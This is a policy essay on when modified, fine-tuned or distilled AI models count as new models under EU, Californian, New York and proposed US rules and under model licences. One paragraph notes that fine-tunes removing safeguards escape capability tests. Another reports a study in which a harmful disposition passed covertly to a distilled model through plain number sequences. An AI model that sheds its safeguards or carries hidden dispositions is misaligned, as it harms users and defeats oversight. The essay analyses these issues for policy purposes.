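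*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly. An evaluator can compare the original and modified models' scores on a range of abilities, or compare their answers to individual questions. The second method is more sensitive. Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly have the same score, but one may be right and the other wrong on as many as 400 of them.

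Because testing is slow and expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures, such as the amount of compute or data used and the fine-tuning method. They would first run experiments to see how well each predicts changes in behaviour. The EU has adopted one of these measures, compute, with a threshold based on how much it expects a modification of that size to change a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers and say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

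EU law already has a test of this kind for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The change need not involve a minimum amount of computing. This definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that developers will soon be able to promise how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour.

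Capability tests miss the removal of safeguards, which leaves a model's scores about the same and changes only which requests it refuses. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would have reduced the safety duties for a derived model on several conditions, one of which was that it scored no higher than its parent on leading benchmarks. That condition would catch a fine-tune that teaches new skills, but not a change that only removes safeguards. A regulator would need to test abilities and safeguards separately, and a quick first screen, such as whether the modifier trained on dangerous material, may be more useful than a precise count of operations.

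### Distillation, where nobody copies anything

Copyright doesn't stop others from imitating a program's behaviour, so a developer who trains a distilled model has probably not infringed any copyright in the original weights, if there is one. But safety law is about behaviour, so it doesn't matter that nobody copied the weights if the new model can do the same dangerous things.

The compute tests mostly treat a distilled model as unrelated to its source. SB 1047 defined every kind of derivative as "a copy" of a covered model, which excluded distilled models. The developer of a distilled model would have had duties only if that model's own training exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. The EU treats whoever trains a distilled model as the provider of a new model if it is large enough to count as general-purpose.

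The Commission's guidelines count part of the original model's contribution to a new one. To estimate whether a model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a provider must include the computing used to generate its synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. It need not include the training of the model that generated them. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens written by a larger model with 200 billion weights. The training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the data, at two operations per weight for each token, takes another 6 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.23 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. If the larger model's owner had published the same tokens, an identical model would be under it. The Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and for distilled models this power may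 matter more than the FLOP count.

Some developers combine distillation with fine-tuning. The model in *s1* started from Alibaba's weights and learned from solutions that one of Google's Gemini models had written. Chae and colleagues, who surveyed licences, found the same combination at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, and report that its distilled models come under both the MIT licence and the licence of the base model each started from. The weights and behaviour of such models come from different sources, so a rule that recognises only one original developer will miss the other source.

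Training on another model's outputs can also pass on traits that nobody notices in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a model that preferred owls generated plain sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only when both had started from the same or a closely matched base model. A harmful disposition spread in the same way. Inspecting a distilled model's training data therefore may not reveal what it will inherit.

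### Licences and quarrels between laboratories

Licence writers saw the problem before legislators did. Under Stable Diffusion's 2022 Open RAIL-M licence, a model trained on the original's outputs to "perform similarly to the Model" counts as a derivative. Google's terms for its open-weight Gemma models define derivatives similarly. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Earlier Llama licences banned using outputs to improve other companies' models.

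These clauses cover much more than copyright does, so they depend on contract and share its weaknesses. Chae and colleagues point out how unclear the limits become once "derivative" includes fine-tunes, outputs and models distilled from outputs. Copyleft licences were designed with programmers who modify or link code in mind. Under the widest of these meanings, such a licence would extend to any model that learned from even a few pages of another model's text.

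The laboratories also use their terms of service against distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said they had broken its terms and its restrictions on access from China, and warned that models made this way might lack safeguards. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. These disputes are as much about commercial advantage and national rivalry as about safety. Neither complaint depended on a claim that the Chinese models contained American weights.

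In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a safety bill, the RAISE Act, that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This is the most direct attempt to treat learned behaviour as a form of descent. It would still have been hard to enforce against a developer who denied using another model's outputs, because the weights would not prove it either way. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's newer law.

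### SB 53 and the bills in Congress

California's newer law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, took effect in January 2026 and has no category of derivative models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. A person is a frontier developer only if they use, or plan to use, that much computing themselves. Someone who spends $80 or $10 million fine-tuning another company's frontier model therefore has no duties under the act.

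The original developer's duties are also narrower in SB 53 than in SB 1047. The developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the act does not define that phrase. Nor does it hold the developer responsible for other people's versions, and it thus avoids the criticism that dominated much of the debate over SB 1047. However, it also requires nobody to test a model after a third party removes its safeguards. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

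Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of the proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways that harm third parties.

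Approval and liability rules both depend heavily on what counts as a new model. If approval covers one set of weights, a developer that corrects a fault by fine-tuning needs permission to release the correction. If it covers all later versions, the developer can change the model's behaviour after the government has tested it. Making developers liable for their models raises the same difficulty when the model that caused the damage is a fine-tuned copy, a merge of two companies' models, or a distilled model that contains none of the developer's weights.
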